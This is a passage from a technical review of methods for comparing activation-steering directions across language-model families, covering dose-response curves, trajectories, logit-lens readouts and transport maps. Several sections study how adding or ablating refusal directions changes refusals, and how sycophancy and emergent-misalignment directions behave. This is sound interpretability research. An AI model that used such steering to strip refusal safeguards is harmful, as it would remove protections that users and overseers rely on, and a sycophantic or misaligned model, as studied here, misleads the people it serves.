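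In the range measured, B needs about 0.1 more dose than A for the same increase in refusals. A simple error in the dose scale is unlikely to explain this difference. If we had misjudged the length of B's activations, all of B's doses would be wrong by the same factor, but B needs twice A's dose to reach 0.10 and only about a third more to reach 0.60. A threshold would fit better, for example if B's harmless prompts normally lie further from the region in which it refuses.

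The match doesn't show much beyond that. We picked the shift after seeing the curves, so part of the agreement comes from that choice. The shift can't be exact near zero, because both effects are zero at a dose of zero by definition. A's curve flattens after a dose of 0.3, and the comparison doesn't include the corresponding part of B's curve. If the shift is real, B's effect at a dose of 0.5 should be about 0.65, and an effect of 0.90 would refute it. The curves also cover only refusals of one set of prompts, so a direction for refusal and a direction that makes the model distrust the user could have the same curve here but different effects on other readouts.

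Some readouts have several possible outcomes, such as refusing, answering in part and answering in full. We can then compare the models' probability distributions, and Jensen-Shannon divergence is a common choice:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ/Mᵢ), with M = ½(P + Q)

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no outcome. The models must have the same list of outcomes, usually with a category for everything else. We compute the divergence from probabilities rather than effects, because effects can be negative, so it also reflects differences between the unsteered models. For example, if steering raises the refusal rate from 0.10 to 0.50 in one model and from 0.50 to 0.90 in another, the effect is 0.40 in both, but the divergence between the models is 0.15 both before and after steering. To judge the direction, we therefore need the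 divergences from before and after steering.

A ratio of effects at one dose is the least reliable comparison, because it can change greatly with the dose. In the table above, B's effect is a fifth of A's at the lowest dose and nearly equal at the highest. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found the same problem in real curves when comparing each model's behavior in ordinary chat with its behavior as an agent that uses tools over many turns. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect in agent use was 0.07 times the effect in chat at one dose and 1.11 times at another. For one of the directions in Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio fell from 10.05 at one dose to 0.84 at another. In all five comparisons that Pinto could score, steering looked stronger in agent use at some doses and weaker at others.

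Pinto's alternative is to compare midpoints, the doses at which the fitted curves reach half of their range. Llama's midpoint was 4.8 in chat and 5.9 in agent use, although a stricter secondary analysis could not rule out a shift of zero. From chat to agent use, the midpoint fell from 33.0 to 20.6 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 2,320 to 1,434 in Gemma-3-12B. Gemma's drop was far larger in absolute terms, but its agent midpoint was 62 per cent of its chat midpoint, close to Qwen's 63 per cent. Ratios of midpoints don't depend on the units of the dose, so they are also attractive for comparing families.

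Shifting the curve sideways fitted better than stretching it vertically in all five comparisons. But the curves were not exact copies of each other, since in three of the five the shift at a quarter of the full effect differed from the shift at three quarters.

Fitted midpoints can also be badly wrong. In OLMo-2-7B, one response rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30 and dropped to about zero at 43, once the model's output had become incoherent. The fitting procedure put the midpoint on the falling part of the curve, which produced an apparent shift of +20.4. The shift was −3.6 when calculated from the doses at which the curves first crossed one half. Pinto excluded the case. The measurement therefore needs a coherence score at every dose, because otherwise the effects of incoherent output can be mistaken for a finding.

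### Dose-response curves in different families

Yu and colleagues measured slopes in 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral lines, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half were versions of the same models further trained to follow instructions. The concepts were the five moral concerns in moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concept, they extracted a difference of means from about 200 short scenarios, then measured how far the expected rating on the matching part of the questionnaire moved as the dose changed.

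In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concept, the rating rose with the dose and a straight line accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variation. This apparent broad agreement between families is partly a result of the procedure, because Yu and colleagues searched all layers for one that met these conditions in each combination. The result means that such a layer nearly always exists. Many smooth curves also look straight over a narrow range of doses.

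The slopes differ greatly between base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was 0.41 for the base model and 1.42 for the instruction-tuned version. At the top dose of 0.20, those slopes correspond to shifts of about 0.08 and 0.28 points on the five-point scale. In Mistral-7B, the slope rose from 0.13 to 2.62, a factor of 20. In the Qwen models, the slopes were instead two to four times as steep in the base versions. The two versions of Mistral therefore differ far more from each other than the instruction-tuned Mistral and Llama do. Someone who mixes base and instruction-tuned models when comparing families could easily mistake the effect of later training for an effect of the family.

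Comparing several concepts in one model avoids part of the dose problem. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the slope per unit of raw push was 0.239 for care, 0.191 for fairness, 0.187 for sanctity, 0.081 for loyalty and 0.041 for authority. If we measured all five at the same layer, an error in the estimated activation length would change every slope by the same factor and leave their ratios unchanged. We could then test whether care also moves about six times as easily as authority in another model family, and the result wouldn't depend on the dose scale.

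That scale can greatly change how the sycophancy curves compare. Kelkar and colleagues found a steeper curve in Qwen than in Gemma, but they swept coefficients up to 5,000 in Gemma and up to 500 in Qwen. They set these ranges by watching where each model's output broke down, not by measuring activation lengths. At the coefficients they settled on, 2,000 for Gemma and 200 for Qwen, the sycophancy vector lowered the log-odds by 0.88 in Gemma and by 1.97 in Qwen. Qwen is therefore about 22 times as sensitive as Gemma per unit of raw coefficient, but 2.2 times as sensitive if we treat those two coefficients as the same dose.

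Some of the remaining difference isn't due to sycophancy. Random vectors with the same coefficients lowered the log-odds by an average of 0.22 in Gemma and 1.10 in Qwen. Subtracting these averages leaves 0.66 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen, which are fairly close. But the random vectors varied so much in Qwen that its figure is very uncertain.

Adding two other role vectors, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy in Gemma, while subtracting them reduced it in Qwen. If this is right, vectors with the same name and recipe have different functional signatures in the two models. But the evidence from Qwen is weak. Subtracting the Contrarian vector lowered the log-odds by 2.27, only 1.4 standard deviations more than the average random vector did.

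One readout is also not enough to identify a direction within a single model. Every role vector, including the Skeptic vector, had an absolute cosine below 0.17 with the sycophancy vector of the same model. Yet the Skeptic and sycophancy vectors have similar entries in the table of log-odds and rates above. They may differ in their effects on tone, factual accuracy or other tasks, which only a wider signature could reveal.

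### Which words does a direction promote?

The list of words that a direction makes more likely is more informative than a single rate. Ognev and colleagues compared such lists in four base models with one to two billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Each model normally gets its own dictionary, but they trained one for all four models, with separate parts for translating each model's activations into it and back. Each latent therefore has its own direction in each model, and the training pushes the four directions to represent the same thing.

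To test whether they also do the same thing, Ognev and colleagues added each of 280 latents' directions in each model, at four times the latent's typical strong activation. They listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most, decoded them into strings and measured the overlap between every pair of models. The median overlap was 0.19, compared with 0.00 when the two models' lists came from different latents.

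The overlap of 0.19 is low but still informative, because mismatched latents don't overlap. They would if the lists were full of common words that any strong push promotes. The true agreement in meaning is probably higher than 0.19, since the comparison counts only identical strings. For example, one latent for geological layers promoted words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen, which counts as no overlap. But an average latent might score lower, because Ognev and colleagues selected most of the 280 latents for being used by all the models and having activations that correlated between models.

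They also steered with 12 latents and had a language model judge whether the intended concept appeared in the text, without telling it the condition. At a dose of 1, a latent's own strong natural activation, the share of texts containing the concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. At a dose of 2, it rose by 30 to 42 points, but the text became clearly less coherent. With random latents at matched strength, the share stayed within 4 points of the baseline. Three models with residual streams of equal width had nearly identical dose-response curves. Directions for broad topics such as geology or religion worked in most models, while latents that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, never produced their concept at any dose.

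The latents are much more consistent across models in what they respond to than in what they cause. Ognev and colleagues wrote a description of each latent and scored how well it predicted the latent's activity in each model. These scores correlated at about 0.9 between models. Scores for whether intervening on the latent produced the described behaviour correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46. The researchers conclude that "functional alignment is partial". A shared latent is a good first guide to what its direction will do in another model, but the effect still has to be tested there.

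### A large effect from a borrowed direction

So far, each direction was applied to the model it came from. Syed also applied directions from one model family to another, in a study of emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated prompts. Syed fine-tuned a Qwen, a Gemma, a Llama and a Ministral model, each with one to three billion parameters, on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Each model's direction is its average last-layer activation after fine-tuning minus the average before.

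The readout was "code spillover", which is how many answers to 115 prompts contained code or referred to insecure code. It is a narrow measure of misalignment, because an answer can be harmful without containing code. Syed describes the prompts as non-coding, but 15 belong to a coding category, where code in the answer is not unusual.

Subtracting each model's native direction reduced spillover from 70 to 32 answers in Qwen, from 83 to 32 in Llama, from 49 to 28 in Gemma and from 55 to 17 in Ministral. Adding the direction to the original models had much less effect. Spillover rose from 4 to 14 answers in Qwen and stayed at 4 in the other three. All four directions therefore suppress the behaviour when subtracted, but only Qwen's increases it when added. Testing only one sign of the dose would have missed half of this pattern.

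For the cross-family test, Syed fitted a linear map between the activations of each pair of models, applied the map to the direction, and subtracted the result from the second model's activations. Six of the 12 ordered pairs showed a substantial effect.

| From → to | Spillover before | Spillover after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Llama | 79 | 33 | −46 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 70 | 27 | −43 |
| Qwen → Ministral | 55 | 30 | −25 |
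| Gemma → Llama | 79 | 56 | −23 |
| Gemma → Ministral | 55 | 35 | −20 |
| Ministral → Llama | 82 | 69 | −13 |

In the other six pairs, spillover changed by one answer at most. In all six pairs with larger changes, a random vector of the same length achieved at least half of the effect, so the table alone doesn't show that the models share a direction. Syed concludes that the borrowed directions change behaviour, but not because of where they point. This includes the Gemma direction, which reduced spillover in Qwen by more than Qwen's native direction did. The native directions passed the random-vector check in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, but in Gemma the outcome depended on which random vector was used.

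A likely explanation is that the direction borrowed from Gemma was much longer than Qwen's native direction. In the two checks in Qwen, a random vector as long as the native direction changed at most 2 answers, while one as long as the borrowed direction removed at least 22. These random vectors should differ mainly in length, so the native and borrowed directions were probably not compared at equal doses. Syed also reports that Gemma and Qwen are good "donors" of directions and Llama a poor one, which may partly reflect which maps produce long vectors. Rescaling every borrowed direction to the length of the native one and repeating the dose-response curves would test this.

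## How can the course of an intervention be compared between models?

A trajectory under intervention is the sequence of changes that follows when a researcher adds or ablates a direction. A final refusal rate does not show this sequence, but we can follow it through the later layers, the tokens the model then writes, or its answers to later questions.

Suppose that adding each model's native refusal direction raises the refusal rate by 40 points in both a Llama and a Qwen model. The Llama model might decline in its first sentence, while the Qwen model starts to help and breaks off two paragraphs later. Both directions would still have the same entry in the table of effects. Such matches can easily be coincidences, because very different internal changes all end in either refusing or answering. Trajectories are less likely to match by coincidence, because many more values have to agree. Comparing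 them requires a way to line up models with different numbers of layers and answers of different lengths.

### Following a change through the later layers

To record the change, we run the same prompt with and without the intervention and subtract the residual streams at each layer b:

δ_b = x′_b − x_b

At the layer of the intervention, δ is the vector we added. Later blocks change its length and direction. We can compare δ's length and its angle to the added vector between models, but not its entries, because rotating a model's coordinates changes only the entries.

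Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, split the change at a later layer b into a part along the change at an earlier layer a and a part s perpendicular to it:

δ_b = (1 + q) δ_a + s

With ρ for the length of s divided by the length of δ_a, the gain G, which is the length of δ_b divided by that of δ_a, follows from Pythagoras:

G² = (1 + q)² + ρ²

For example, let δ_a = (2, 0) and δ_b = (1, 3). Then 1 + q is 0.5, ρ is 1.5 and G is about 1.58. The layers in between halved the component along the original direction but added a perpendicular component, so the total change became about 58 per cent longer.

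If δ_b were (1, −3) instead, q, ρ and G would be the same. But if the model refuses more when the second coordinate is high, the original δ_b raises refusals and the new one lowers them. Two trajectories can therefore match in every length and still have opposite effects. To tell them apart, we can also record g · δ_b at each layer, where g is the gradient of a refusal score, which gives how fast the score rises for a small step along each coordinate. This is a dot product, so it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates either.

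In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues reworded questions instead of adding a direction. They used 500 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of rewrite, and compared activations at the last token of the prompt in Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B. When a model had answered the original question correctly, the rewrite made its answer wrong about 8 per cent of the time in Qwen and about 7 per cent in Gemma. They predicted these failures from three numbers: how far the right answer had been ahead before the rewrite, the length of δ at the start of a window of layers, and the gain across that window. On new questions and new kinds of rewrite, the prediction ranked a failure above a success 95 per cent of the time in Qwen and 91 per cent in Gemma. With the right answer's lead alone, the figures were 87 and 79 per cent.

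The same measurements worked in both models, but at different depths. The best window was layers 52 to 54 of 64 in Qwen (relative depth of about 0.81 to 0.84) and layers 38 to 45 of 60 in Gemma (about 0.63 to 0.75). When Hu and colleagues fitted the prediction in Qwen and applied it to Gemma, it scored 0.811 with Qwen's relative depths in both models and 0.900 with each model's own window. In the other direction, the scores were 0.891 and 0.943. This suggests that layers should be matched by what happens in them rather than by relative depth. The comparison somewhat favours the models' own windows, because the researchers chose those windows by looking at the same models' failures.

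The study also allows for "family-specific trajectories", where a family is a kind of rewrite, not a model family. The idea is that a checklist and a distracting sentence can move the activations along different paths, while the same three numbers predict whether the answer fails in both cases.

On a second set of questions, adding length and gain to the right answer's lead didn't improve the prediction. In Qwen, the three numbers together scored 0.926 and the lead alone scored 0.956, though neither figure is precise because there were only 15 failures. The evidence that orientation matters is stronger. For 72 failed rewrites in Qwen, moving the activation at layer 54 halfway back to its value for the original question corrected 51 per cent of the answers, while a random push of the same length corrected 3 per cent.

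### Starting the intervention later and later

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, instead measured the course of an effect by repeating one intervention at successively later layers. The study covers 22 models, 16 from the Qwen line and two each from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral lines. Each conversation contains a yes/no question, such as whether chess is a sport, with an answer that Armstrong inserted. A second question about the same thing follows. The effect is how much the log-odds of "yes" on the second question change when the inserted answer is Yes instead of No.

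The two conversations differ only in one token, which is Yes in one and No in the other, so the difference between their residual streams at that token is a direction for having answered Yes. Armstrong added this direction to the No conversation at that token, at one of 13 evenly spaced layers at a time, and computed how much of the effect of changing No to Yes it reproduced. At the embedding, the share is 1 because the addition turns the No token into a Yes token. The share falls at later layers because attention has already carried information about the original No to later tokens. The curve therefore shows the depth at which attention carries the answer to the rest of the conversation.

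In the Qwen models, the share stayed near 1 until 35 to 65 per cent of the depth and then dropped steeply. In the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, it began to fall at 15 to 30 per cent of the depth and declined gradually. In Llama-3.1-70B, about 18 per cent of the effect still depended on the answer token in the final layers. We can't say how typical the gradual decline is of the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, because we have only two models from each.

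An ablation would not have revealed this difference. When Armstrong ablated a single direction, common to all the questions, in every layer where the share falls, at most 17 per cent of the effect remained in any of the 22 models. Ablating a random direction in the instruction-tuned models left between 75 and 106 per cent.

Armstrong also avoided matching individual layers between models. The ablation runs from the last measured layer where the share is at least 0.9 to the first later layer where it is at most 0.1, wherever these lie in a given model. Aligning models by such events allows comparison across different depths, but a single event isn't enough, as this invented example shows.

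| Relative depth | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in model A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Share in model B | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Both curves cross one half at a relative depth of 0.5, so we would find no difference if we compared only their midpoints. But A's curve falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over 60 per cent of the model's depth, and B's over only 20 per cent. We should report the midpoint, the width of the fall and the largest gap between the curves. We also have to decide how to align the models' depths before we see the results, for example by using other directions. If we could stretch the depth axis freely afterwards, we could make any two steadily falling curves coincide.

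Whether the gap between two trajectories counts as small depends on how much the trajectories of unrelated directions differ. These may differ less than expected, because trained models make different changes more alike. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed for each layer the matrix describing how a small change at its input alters its output. They multiplied these matrices to get the effect of a small early change on the final residual stream, and summarised the product by its effective rank, which is n if the outgoing change spreads evenly over n dimensions and lower if a few of them dominate.

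From the first layer to the last, the effective rank was about 7 in Llama 3.1 8B, out of 4,096 dimensions, and about 6 in Gemma 4 E4B. In OLMo 3 7B it was about 42, compared with about 326 in the same model before training, so training produces most of the squeezing. Many different small pushes at an early layer will therefore end up in the same few dimensions. Agreement near the end of a trajectory is then weaker evidence than agreement soon after the intervention. (The calculation holds for small changes, and a strong steering push may behave differently.)

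### When a vocabulary readout shows almost nothing

The logit lens turns the activations at each layer into a list of likely next tokens. It does this by applying the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at that layer, as if the model ended there. We could compare these lists between models and so avoid the coordinate problem, but an intervention can work without clearly changing them.

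Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested this with function vectors, which are directions for a task such as naming a country's capital. Nadaf computed each vector as the difference of means between prompts with and without worked examples of the task. The tests covered 12 tasks in six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Llama, a Gemma and a Mistral model. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, steering with the function vector raised accuracy above a 10 per cent threshold, but the logit lens on the unsteered model didn't reach that threshold at any layer. The lens was counted as correct if the right token was among its ten highest-scoring tokens. The reverse occurred in only 3 combinations, all in Mistral models. In the base Llama model, steering towards capitals reached 88 per cent accuracy, while the lens never got above 5.6 per cent.

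The readout *after* steering matters more for trajectories. For the same Llama model and task, it rose to at most 7.8 per cent at any layer. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering raised the readout for the colours of objects from 1.2 to 91.8 per cent. Nadaf suggests that function vectors write the answer into the residual stream in Mistral, but change how later blocks process the text in Llama and Gemma.

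Part of this contrast may come from the scoring. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual prediction for the next token, so it would show the capital there if the steered Llama model began its reply with it. But Nadaf counted a steered answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, usually up to five. A model that writes a filler word first can therefore be scored as correct even when the lens doesn't show the capital. If Llama tends to do this and Mistral doesn't, the readouts would differ even if the vectors worked in the same way.

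Nadaf also checked whether better decoders would find the answers. Correcting each layer's scale and offset before applying the lens closed only one of the 14 gaps counted in this analysis. A small neural network trained on the unsteered activations recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 original cases. For the colours of objects, the network had learned which colours are common, not which object has which colour. It appeared to do very well in all six models, but it did as well or better when trained on randomly reassigned colours.

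A logit-lens curve that is flat across some layers is therefore not evidence that the intervention has no effect there. If the curve rises in Mistral and stays flat in Llama, we need a second measurement, such as the share of the effect that intervening at each layer reproduces, before concluding that the directions work differently.

### Following a change over the generated text

Comparing activations token by token is harder because the steered and unsteered answers soon contain different words. By the fiftieth token, a difference in the activations may reflect the intervention or just the different text.

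One solution is to run the model with and without the intervention on the same written answer and record how the probability of each next token changes. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues changed a hint in the prompt but kept Qwen3-32B's written reasoning the same. They then inserted the sideways part of the resulting change into the activations and measured the probability of the answer the hint pointed to. A gradient estimate correctly predicted whether this probability would rise or fall in 73 of 82 problems. They chose this measure only after their planned test, which required a positive average effect, had failed.

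Holding the text fixed isolates the direct effect, but it excludes the effects of the model reading its own earlier words. If a steered model writes "I'm sorry" in its first sentence, that phrase makes a refusal more likely even if the researcher stops steering. To include these effects, we have to let the model write freely and compare the answers in larger steps, such as sentences.

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, offer a way to describe such a course. MetaSteer itself steers by training small changes to a model's attention weights, so it doesn't use a fixed direction, but the way they analyse trajectories doesn't depend on this. They split each answer into segments, roughly sentences, and average the activations over each segment's tokens. This average is the answer's position at step t, written p_t. From it they compute

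velocity: v_t = p_{t+1} − p_t

acceleration: a_t = v_{t+1} − v_t

They also compute a curvature, which measures how sharply the path bends at three consecutive positions.

To compare two answers, they match the segments in order and drop whatever is left of the longer answer. They take the cosine between the matched vectors and average over the steps. Curvature is a single number per step, so they use a correlation instead. As a control, they shuffle the segments of every answer and repeat the calculation.

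The data are 2,550 answers to 381 instructions, each written to express one of 70 concepts. The table gives the average similarity of answers to the same instruction for six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen lines. "In context" means the model read each segment after the preceding ones, and "alone" means it read the segment by itself.

| Measure | In context, original order | In context, shuffled | Alone, original order | Alone, shuffled |
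|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.819 | 0.808 | 0.864 | 0.811 |
| Velocity | 0.305 | 0.057 | 0.289 | 0.001 |
| Acceleration | 0.269 | 0.024 | 0.269 | 0.002 |
| Curvature | 0.361 | 0.324 | 0.289 | 0.018 |

Shuffling hardly changes the position similarity of 0.819, probably because all activations in a model share a large common part. The high value is therefore weak evidence of agreement. If one answer moves from (10, 0) to (10, 1) and another from (10, 0) to (10, −1), their final positions have a cosine of 0.98, although the answers moved in opposite directions. Velocity subtracts the common part, so the cosine between the two velocities is −1. The shuffled control also shows that curvature is informative only when the model reads each segment alone.

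Answers that shared a concept had an average velocity similarity of 0.155 in context, compared with 0.305 for answers that shared an instruction. The course of an answer therefore depends more on the instruction than on the concept. To find out what a direction contributes, we should compare steered and unsteered answers to the same instruction.

All six models had velocity similarities between 0.300 and 0.308. They all read the same texts from an existing dataset rather than writing the answers themselves, and Jafari and colleagues computed every cosine within a single model. The agreement between families therefore shows that the models represent the order of the same texts in similarly structured ways, but not that an intervention takes the same course in each.

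To test that, each model would have to write its own steered and unsteered answers. A third model could then read them all, which would put the trajectories in common coordinates, but these trajectories would describe the text and not the internal states of the steered models. To compare the internal states, we could compute the velocity similarity of every pair of answers within each steered model and check whether the same pairs are similar in both models.

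We would also have to choose how to align the answers. Matching segments by number leaves the end of the longer answer unmatched, and one extra introductory sentence shifts every later match by a step. Matching by the fraction of the answer completed covers both answers in full, but it pairs each part of a short refusal with a much longer part of an explanation. For refusal, it may be best to align the answers at the first sentence that contains a refusal and to report separately how late that sentence comes.

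### Asking questions after the intervention

A model's state can also affect its later answers without affecting its current one. Suppose a model reads a short program and ends with register A holding 4 and register B holding 2. After another program, A holds 4 and B holds 7. If we ask for A, the answer is 4 in both cases. If we first tell the model to copy B into A, the answers are 2 and 7. We can distinguish the two states only by what the model would do next.

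Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*. They run the model on an opening text and store its hidden state h. They then draw an operation k, such as querying, comparing, inverting or updating, from a fixed bank, add it to the text as a continuation, and record the probabilities of the model's responses. Because they store h before the draw, it can't contain information about which operation comes next.

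Repeating this for all the operations in the bank K gives the state's future signature, which is a set of probability distributions:

Σ(h) = {P(y | opening text, k) for every k in K}

The distance between two states is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their responses to the same operation, averaged over the operations. In the register example, if the model is certain of its answers and we use just the two operations, the divergences are 0 and 1, so the distance is 0.5.

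Ma and colleagues use these signatures to ask how a model stores what it will need later. They train an encoder that compresses h into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the state from the code, and they compare four designs:

- *Shared* uses one code for all operations.
- *Local* uses a separate code for each operation.
- *Mixture* blends shared and separate codes.
- *Distributed* spreads the information over several components, with no single bottleneck.

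The researchers choose the design with the shortest description, provided that its rebuilt states stay close enough to the originals in future signature for every type of task. The data come in 20 blocks, and each design has to predict the signatures in every block after training only on the earlier ones. Good predictions shorten the description, while parameters and other complexity lengthen it. The tasks involve graphs of relations, programs with registers, and logical proofs. Each type has 16 operations for training and four held back.

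| Design | Qwen2.5-1.5B, length | Qwen2.5-1.5B, distance | Llama-3-8B, length | Llama-3-8B, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1.292 | 0.341 | 1.187 | 0.328 |
| Local | 1.508 | 0.343 | 1.481 | 0.331 |
| Mixture | 1.672 | 0.349 | 1.594 | 0.336 |
| Distributed | 1.981 | 0.352 | 1.863 | 0.339 |

Shared scores best in both models, by 0.216 in Qwen and 0.294 in Llama, and the confidence intervals exclude zero. A coarser check on other models, including a Mistral and a Gemma model, also favoured Shared. But the distances are almost the same for all four designs, so Shared scores best because its code is shorter, not because it preserves the signatures better. The divergence averages about 0.34 and can't exceed 1, or 0.69 with natural logarithms, so even the best code preserves the signatures only roughly.

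Ma and colleagues also inserted codes from one text into another. They scored whether the intended part of the state changed, whether the rest stayed the same, and whether irrelevant content stayed out. With Shared codes, the combined score was 0.88 when both texts came from the same type of task, 0.78 across types and 0.53 with a random donor. We would expect this order if the codes carry usable content, but the random-donor result shows that much of the score doesn't depend on inserting the right content.

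The most useful check used small transformers that the researchers had built to follow one of the four designs, so the right answer was known. The method used only their activations and future signatures. It identified 14 of 16 correctly, including all the Shared, Mixture and Distributed models. Of the four Local models, it labelled one as Shared and one as Mixture. It therefore wrongly labelled one of the 12 models that weren't Shared as Shared, an error rate of 8.3 per cent, above the researchers' tolerance of 5 per cent. With so few models, a true error rate of nearly 40 per cent would still be compatible with the result. The distinction between Shared and Local also matters most, because Local was the closest competitor in both Qwen and Llama.

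### From hidden states to directions

These comparisons are all between states *within* one model. Shared wins in both Qwen and Llama, but this doesn't show that their shared codes hold the same information. Although the method doesn't test any direction, we can extend it to directions because the operations are written in ordinary language and we can give them to any model.

We would add each model's native direction to the activations while it reads the opening text, at a matched dose. We would then stop pushing, store the state and draw a question. The stored state should include the keys and values that attention keeps for every token of the opening text, since later tokens read from all of them and not just from the last one. For each question k and possible answer y, the entry is

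E(k, y) = P(y | k, with the direction added earlier) − P(y | k, without it)

As before, we need to use the same list of answers for both models, here "yes", "no" and "anything else". We would also have to check that both models can carry out each operation without steering, since a model that can't may give the same answer whatever we add.

Such a signature could distinguish directions that look the same in a refusal curve. Hypothetically, one direction could make a model refuse, while another makes it believe that requests are dangerous, which also leads to refusals.

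| Question asked after the intervention | Effect of refusal direction on "yes" | Effect of danger direction on "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Will you decline this request? | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Could the request cause harm? | +0.03 | +0.35 |
| Should someone else decline it? | +0.05 | +0.30 |
| Is the request written in English? | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the refusal direction in Qwen has a signature like the first column and the one in Llama has a signature like the second, the two directions differ even though both make the model refuse. To call two signatures similar, we would want them to be clearly closer to each other than to the signatures of other directions in the same models, including on questions we didn't use to choose doses and layers.

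Armstrong's study comes close to this design. In one experiment, at the token of the first answer, Armstrong added a step of fixed size along the shared direction for having answered Yes, then recorded how the answer to the next question changed. In most of the models, the answer moved towards "yes" on some questions and towards "no" on others. The share of questions on which it moved towards "no" was 88 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, 49 per cent in Mistral-7B, 43 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 33 per cent in Gemma-2-9B (all instruction-tuned).

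Model family alone doesn't explain these differences. In two Qwen models trained further from the same base model, the shares were 14 and 96 per cent, compared with 0 in the base model. The system prompt also matters. When Armstrong asked the second of these Qwen models to act as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of question pairs in which a first Yes made a second "yes" more likely rose from 12 to 81 per cent. To compare future signatures between Llama and Qwen, we therefore have to give both models the same system prompts, and use more than one.

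## How can a direction be carried from one model into another and tested there?

A functional signature describes what a direction does in its own model. The second way to compare function is to carry a direction from model A into model B, add it there, and check whether it has the same effect as in A.

To carry the refusal direction from Llama to Qwen, a researcher fits a transport map, which turns Llama activations into Qwen activations, applies it to the direction and adds the result to Qwen's residual stream. The natural yardstick is Qwen's native direction:

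share = (effect of the carried direction in B) / (effect of B's native direction in B)

If the carried direction raises Qwen's refusal rate by 20 percentage points and the native direction raises it by 40, the share is 0.5. Both effects are measured in Qwen, so it doesn't matter if Llama refuses more readily. But the share also depends on the map between the models, so a low share can mean either that Qwen has nothing corresponding to Llama's direction or that the map is poor.

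### Fitting a map on paired activations

Let xᵢ be model A's activation at the last token of text i, and yᵢ model B's activation for the same text. Linear regression looks for the matrix M and the offset b with the smallest total squared error:

minimise Σᵢ ‖M xᵢ + b − yᵢ‖²

For a map from Llama to Qwen, M has 3,584 rows and 4,096 columns, so the prediction for each Qwen coordinate uses 4,096 weights. With fewer than 4,096 texts, regression can usually fit every text exactly and still predict new texts badly. Researchers therefore often use ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖M‖² to the error, where ‖M‖² is the sum of M's squared entries. They choose the λ that gives the lowest error on texts left out of the fit.

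A direction is a difference between activations, so the offset cancels:

(M(x + v) + b) − (Mx + b) = Mv

A Procrustes map minimises the same error but may only rotate and reflect. After subtracting each model's average activation, the problem is

minimise Σᵢ ‖Q xᵢ − yᵢ‖², subject to QᵀQ = I

Since Q doesn't change the length of any xᵢ, the error is smallest when the sum of the dot products yᵢ · Qxᵢ is largest. The best Q comes from the matrix C = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ. Like any matrix, C can be written as USVᵀ, where Vᵀ rotates or reflects, S stretches along the axes, and U rotates or reflects again. The best Q is UVᵀ, which leaves out the stretching. If the models have different widths, Q rotates or reflects the part of the space that the two can share and discards the rest.

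Suppose four texts have the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in model A, and (0, 2), (0, −2), (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0) in model B. Model B's activations are model A's rotated by 90 degrees, with one axis doubled and the other halved. Regression reproduces all four exactly. The Procrustes map reproduces the rotation but not the rescaling, so it predicts (0, 1) where model B has (0, 2), and (−1, 0) where it has (−0.5, 0).

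Regression always fits the paired texts at least as well as Procrustes, but a good Procrustes fit is more informative. A rotation preserves every length and angle, so it fits well only if the two models arrange the texts in roughly the same shape. Regression can fit well even when the shapes differ, because a general linear map can stretch one shape into another.

Ridge maps also tend to make carried vectors too short, because the penalty shrinks the weights. Sadeghi and Becker therefore rescale every carried vector to length one before setting the dose. This avoids the unequal lengths that made Syed's borrowed directions hard to interpret.

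### Why steering directions and probes travel by different rules

A steering direction is a change in the activations, so it travels by the same map as the activations, v_B = M v_A. A probe reads a score from the activations, and after the move it should give the same score for the same text. Let N be the map from B back to A, so that x = Ny. Then

w_A · x = w_A · (Ny) = (Nᵀw_A) · y

The carried probe is therefore w_B = Nᵀw_A. It uses the transpose of the *reverse* map.

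Take M = diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. The reverse map is N = diag(0.5, 2). If we carry the vector (1, 1) as a steering direction, it arrives as (2, 0.5). If we carry it as a probe, it arrives as (0.5, 2). The cosine between the two results is

(2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2) / 4.25 = 0.47

Using the wrong one distorts the result. In model A, the probe (1, 1) gives the activations (1, 3) and (3, 1) the same score, 4. In model B, these activations are (2, 1.5) and (6, 0.5). The probe (0.5, 2) still gives both a score of 4, but (2, 0.5) gives 4.75 and 12.25. Steering with the probe vector also causes an error. Adding (0.5, 2) to model B's activations corresponds to adding (0.25, 4) in model A, which is almost entirely along the second coordinate.

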